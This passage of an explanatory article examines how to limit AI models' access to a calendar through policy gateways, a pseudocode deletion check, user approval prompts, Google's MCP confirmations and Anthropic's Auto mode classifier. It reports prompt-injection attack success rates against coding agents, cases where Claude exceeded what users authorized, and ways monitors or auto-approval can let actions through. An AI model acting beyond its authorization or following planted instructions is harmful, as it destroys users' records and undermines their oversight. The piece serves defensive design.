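Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the policy, such as planted text that leads the assistant to choose a worse time for the appointment. As a gateway, it can't check calls to tools built into the host, because those calls never pass through it.

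A more basic problem for past records is that Progent's conditions cover only a call's arguments. A call to delete_event identifies the event by its ID, which doesn't show when the event takes place or who created it. The language model could look up the event and add its ID to the policy, but the protection would depend on the model getting those details right.

### Following one rule through a gateway

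"Delete only future events that this assistant created" is a simple rule to state, and a gateway can enforce it without a language model. When a call to delete_event arrives, the gateway needs four facts:

- **Which assistant sent the call.** Under the July 2026 version of MCP, Model Context Protocol has every request carry the client's name, but the client fills this in itself. The gateway should rely on the credentials the assistant used to sign in to the gateway.
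- **Who created the event.** Google's creator field identifies a person and not an app, so the gateway has to keep its own record. Each time create_event succeeds, it saves the new event's ID and the assistant's identity.
- **When the event starts.** The gateway gets this from Google, since the model could be wrong about it.
- **The current time.** This comes from the gateway's own clock.

The check could look like this:

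```text
check_delete(assistant, calendar_id, event_id):

    event = get the event from Google
    if there is no such event: refuse

    # An occurrence belongs to the series it came from
    original_id = event.series_id, or event.id if it has none
    if created_by[calendar_id, original_id] is not assistant: refuse

    if event is a whole series:
        start = earliest start of any occurrence, including moved ones
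    else:
        start = event.start

    if start is missing or start <= now: refuse

    delete the event, but only if it hasn't changed since the lookup

if anything goes wrong: refuse
```

The last line of the check covers the case where someone else moves or edits the event between the lookup and the deletion. The next line treats every error as a refusal, as ScopeGate does. All-day events are one likely source of errors because they have a date but no start time. The gateway should treat them as starting at midnight in the calendar's time zone.

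Suppose the gateway receives five requests on the morning of Saturday, December 5:

| Event to delete | Who created it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dentist, December 10 | The assistant | Allowed |
| Budget meeting, December 9 | The user | Refused |
| Gym session, December 1 | The assistant | Refused, because it is in the past |
| Spanish lesson, December 7 only | The assistant, as part of a weekly series | Allowed |
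| The whole series of Spanish lessons, which began in October | The assistant | Refused, because it would delete past lessons |

The refusal in the last row protects the record of the autumn's lessons, but the user may have a good reason to stop the series. The assistant could delete the remaining lessons one by one, though it would never finish if the series had no end date. A better gateway would offer to end the series before the next lesson, which keeps the earlier ones. The gateway should make that change itself, so that the assistant never needs permission to edit a series that includes past meetings.

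The gateway also has to block edits to any event or series that has already started. Otherwise, the assistant could use update_event to move the December 1 gym session to next week, then delete it as a future event.

Events the assistant created before the company installed the gateway are not in the gateway's records, so the gateway would block the assistant from deleting them. This will annoy some users, but they can delete those events by hand.

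The gateway can't check whether the user wanted the deletion. If the user asks the assistant to cancel Thursday's dentist appointment and it instead deletes a haircut appointment it had booked for Friday, the gateway would allow the call, because both events are in the future and the assistant created both.

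## Asking the user before each action

If the host had asked "Delete 'Haircut' on Friday, December 11?" before the assistant deleted the wrong appointment, the user would probably have noticed the mistake. Clicking "Allow" on such a prompt is an approval, which is consent to one action when the assistant proposes it.

Approving or refusing an action doesn't change what the assistant's access token permits. If the user refuses to let the assistant delete a haircut appointment, the token still allows the deletion a minute later. Clicking "Allow" can't add access either, so the deletion would fail if the token were read-only.

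### The case for broad access with approvals

There is a good argument for granting the assistant broad access once, through a scope such as calendar.events, and having the user approve each change before it is made. The assistant can then take on tasks that nobody foresaw, and the user can still stop any change.

Users can also judge a concrete action better than an abstract scope. Most people can answer "Move Thursday's budget meeting from 2 p.m. to 4 p.m.?", but far fewer could say what might go wrong with permission to "view and edit events on all your calendars". Scopes and gateway rules also can't determine whether a dentist appointment matters more than the budget meeting this week.

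The argument holds only if users read the prompts and the prompts contain enough information to judge the action. It also applies only to actions that trigger a prompt. A user who lets the assistant read the calendar without asking gets no chance to stop it from copying ten years of events.

### Google's confirmations

Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) announced on November 24 that its Workspace MCP servers, including the Calendar one, were generally available with user confirmations built in. On top of the usual check of the token, a confirmation works roughly like this:

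1. If the user's or administrator's policies require approval for the action, the server returns a short form instead of making the change.
2. The host displays the form, and the user accepts or declines.
3. The server makes the change only if the host sends back an acceptance.

Google's examples of sensitive actions include modifying shared calendar events, sending emails and trashing files, but not deleting an event that only the user can see. The server may well request confirmation for that too. If it doesn't, an assistant could delete a medical appointment from 2019 without Google asking the user to confirm.

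Hosts that can't display the forms have to use the server's reduced address, where some calls may still need approval. An unattended program has no user present to approve its actions, so it can run only those that don't require interactive approval. For example, a company's overnight program might be able to list everyone's meetings but not move a shared one. Approval never overrides an administrator's block.

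#### Who answers the form?

Google's server gets its answer from the host and has no obvious way to check that a person gave it. *MCP Server Elicitations in Codex CLI* (2026) explains that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user's approval policy determines whether such forms appear. One option, whose name begins with "dangerously", accepts all of them automatically. With that option on, Google's server could receive approval for every change to a shared calendar without anyone having seen a prompt.

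Having two layers of prompts can also leave some actions without any prompt. Google says hosts may adjust their generic prompts for its servers so that users don't have to approve the same action twice, but it tells hosts to keep their other permission rules. If a host turned its calendar prompts off, neither the host nor Google would ask the user about actions that Google considers routine.

Assistants that use the ordinary Calendar API avoid Google's confirmations. This should become less common. *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the company's terms will require AI agents to access Calendar and the rest of Workspace through Google's MCP servers from February 1, 2027. The terms won't stop someone intent on stealing data, but most established companies will probably comply. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports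 a backlash from business customers and developers, who complained that the new controls could make agents harder to build.

Under the new terms, some assistants could also gain a confirmation prompt but lose the option of a narrower permission, unless Google's Calendar server starts accepting scopes such as calendar.app.created. Developers who want those scopes currently have to use the ordinary API.

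### When software does the approving

Anthropic's browser extension has a Manual mode, in which Claude asks the user before each action. In Auto mode, an automated check replaces the user's approval. In Skip mode, Claude doesn't ask and nothing checks its actions.

An October 22 update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Subscribers who have never changed the setting may therefore no longer see a prompt before Claude deletes an event. Users who want a prompt can choose Manual or, where available, set the tool to "Always ask".

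Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the check in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A second model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then decides whether the user authorized the action. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous, or the results of tool calls, which might contain planted instructions.

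This defense makes sense for code but would be awkward for a calendar, because a checking model that was given only the event ID in a call to delete_event couldn't distinguish a duplicate lunch from the only record of a medical appointment. Anthropic may give the checking model more information when Claude uses a calendar.

In Claude Code, users can write rules that deny particular tools, and Anthropic says these rules apply in every mode, including the one that bypasses permission prompts. Someone who never wants an assistant to delete events is better off with such a rule than with a prompt.

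OpenAI offers similar choices in ChatGPT, and Codex has both an Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested both companies' coding agents with planted instructions in July 2026. In Codex, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with Full Access and 5.83% with Auto-review. None of the 720 attempts against Anthropic's newest models in Auto mode succeeded, but only 0.09% succeeded without Auto mode's check, so it had very few attacks to stop. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

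### Do people read the prompts?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier article. These figures don't prove that users are careless, because a careful user would approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless.

In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

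| Reviewer | Dangerous commands caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode | 937 of 1,053 | 89.0% |
| At least one of the two | 943 of 1,053 | 89.6% |

The last row follows from Anthropic's report that the testers caught only six commands that Auto mode missed, so adding a human reviewer to the automated check would have achieved almost nothing in this study.

The testers also became less careful as a session went on. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

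Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making Auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a test environment, with nothing of their own at risk. Computer commands are also harder to understand than a prompt like "Delete 'Haircut' on Friday?" Calendar users would probably catch far more than 13.6% of bad requests. The decline over a long session seems more likely to apply to calendar users too, since boredom isn't specific to code.

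Anthropic found a similar pattern in real sessions. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade how harmful the actions were and whether the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the Auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

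Many users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have either used the mode that bypasses them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

People pay more attention to some requests than others. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. They are evidently reading the plans, though they may reject one because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous.

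#### What the automated check misses

The automated check also makes mistakes. Anthropic's earlier article reports a test of Auto mode on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. The check missed 17% of them, or about nine. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. Sometimes it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. For example, if a user approved deleting a duplicate lunch entry from a calendar, the check might also allow the deletion of an entry that only looks like a duplicate.

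Anthropic says the check does not replace careful human review when the stakes are high. The experiment suggests that people don't often review carefully when prompts are frequent.

### Three requests for approval

#### Deleting one event

Approval should work well here. The user gets one question about one event and can compare it with what they asked for.

Asking the user before each action works only if the prompt identifies the event. A host that displays only the tool's name and inputs would show "delete_event" and the event's ID, a string of letters and numbers. The host has to look up the title and date first. It also has to check whether the ID belongs to one event or a whole series, because a user who sees "Delete 'Spanish lesson'?" might think the prompt refers only to next Monday's lesson and approve deleting the whole series, including every past lesson.

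#### Deleting 200 events

Suppose a user asks an assistant to remove duplicate events, and it finds 200 to delete. A host that asks for approval before each deletion would display 200 prompts. At five seconds each, answering them would take about 17 minutes.

Suppose that three of the 200 are the only records of client meetings rather than duplicates. If the user caught bad requests at the testers' late-session rate of 5%, they would have about a 14% chance of stopping at least one of the three deletions. A calendar user would probably do better, but might also click "always allow" after the tenth prompt, and the assistant could then delete events without asking in later tasks too.

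A single "Delete 200 events?" prompt would avoid the tedium of approving each deletion but would hide the three client meetings among the 200. A better approach is to show the planned deletions with the doubtful cases at the top. For example, the host could report that 197 events have an exact copy that will remain, then list the three that don't. The host must also block any deletion that isn't on the list the user approved.

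The user's original request shouldn't count as approval of the whole batch. Anthropic applies this principle in Claude Code, where "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work in a coding project) doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them. Similarly, "tidy up last quarter's meetings" wouldn't authorize deleting 24 of the consultant's meetings.

#### Editing an event without showing the old value

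The consultant's assistant proposes a change to a client meeting on August 12, and the prompt reads "Set 'Client meeting' to 10:00–11:00?" The consultant had extended the entry to 11:25 to record when the meeting ended, so approving the change removes 25 minutes from the invoice, worth $62.50 at $150 an hour. The change looks harmless because the meeting was originally booked for 10:00 to 11:00.

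Even a careful user could approve this edit, because the prompt doesn't show the meeting's original length and the user may not remember how long a meeting in August lasted. Developers can easily make this omission because a call to update_event contains only the new values. To show both the old and new values, the host has to retrieve the event first.

### What a prompt has to show

For consent to be informed, the prompt has to show what will change and what the user could lose:

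| Action | Too little information | Enough to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one event | "Allow delete_event?" | "Delete 'Dr. Shah', March 4, 2019? This is a single past appointment. You can restore it until January 4." |
| Deleting 200 events | "Delete 200 events?" | "Delete 200 events? 197 have an exact copy that will remain. These three don't:" followed by their titles and dates |
| Editing an event | "Set 'Client meeting' to 10:00–11:00?" | "Shorten 'Client meeting' on August 12 from 10:00–11:25 to 10:00–11:00? You can't undo this from the trash." |

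If an event has guests, the prompt should also show whether the change will affect their calendars and whether Google will notify them. For a new guest, it should show their full email address and any notes they will be able to read. If the prompt only read "Add Priya?", the manager could approve it without realizing that Priya would be able to read the salary notes in the budget meeting's description.

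The host or provider should take the event details in the confirmation prompt directly from the calendar. If the model writes the prompt, a model that has confused two meetings will probably describe the wrong one, and planted instructions could make it describe a deletion as routine. Event titles can also mislead the user. An attacker could name an invitation "Duplicate, safe to delete", so the prompt should show who created the event.

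Model Context Protocol, the current standard for server forms, limits them to a flat set of simple fields, such as text. A server could still write the old and new times in a sentence, but the format has no built-in way to compare them side by side or to group 200 events. The draft of the next version requires hosts to make clear which server sent the request and to give users clear ways to decline or cancel.

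Longer prompts take more effort to read, so showing this much detail for every action would make the fatigue worse. The host could skip the prompt when the assistant adds a private appointment with no guests, since the user can easily delete a wrong one, and keep the detailed prompts for deletions, invitations and changes to past events.
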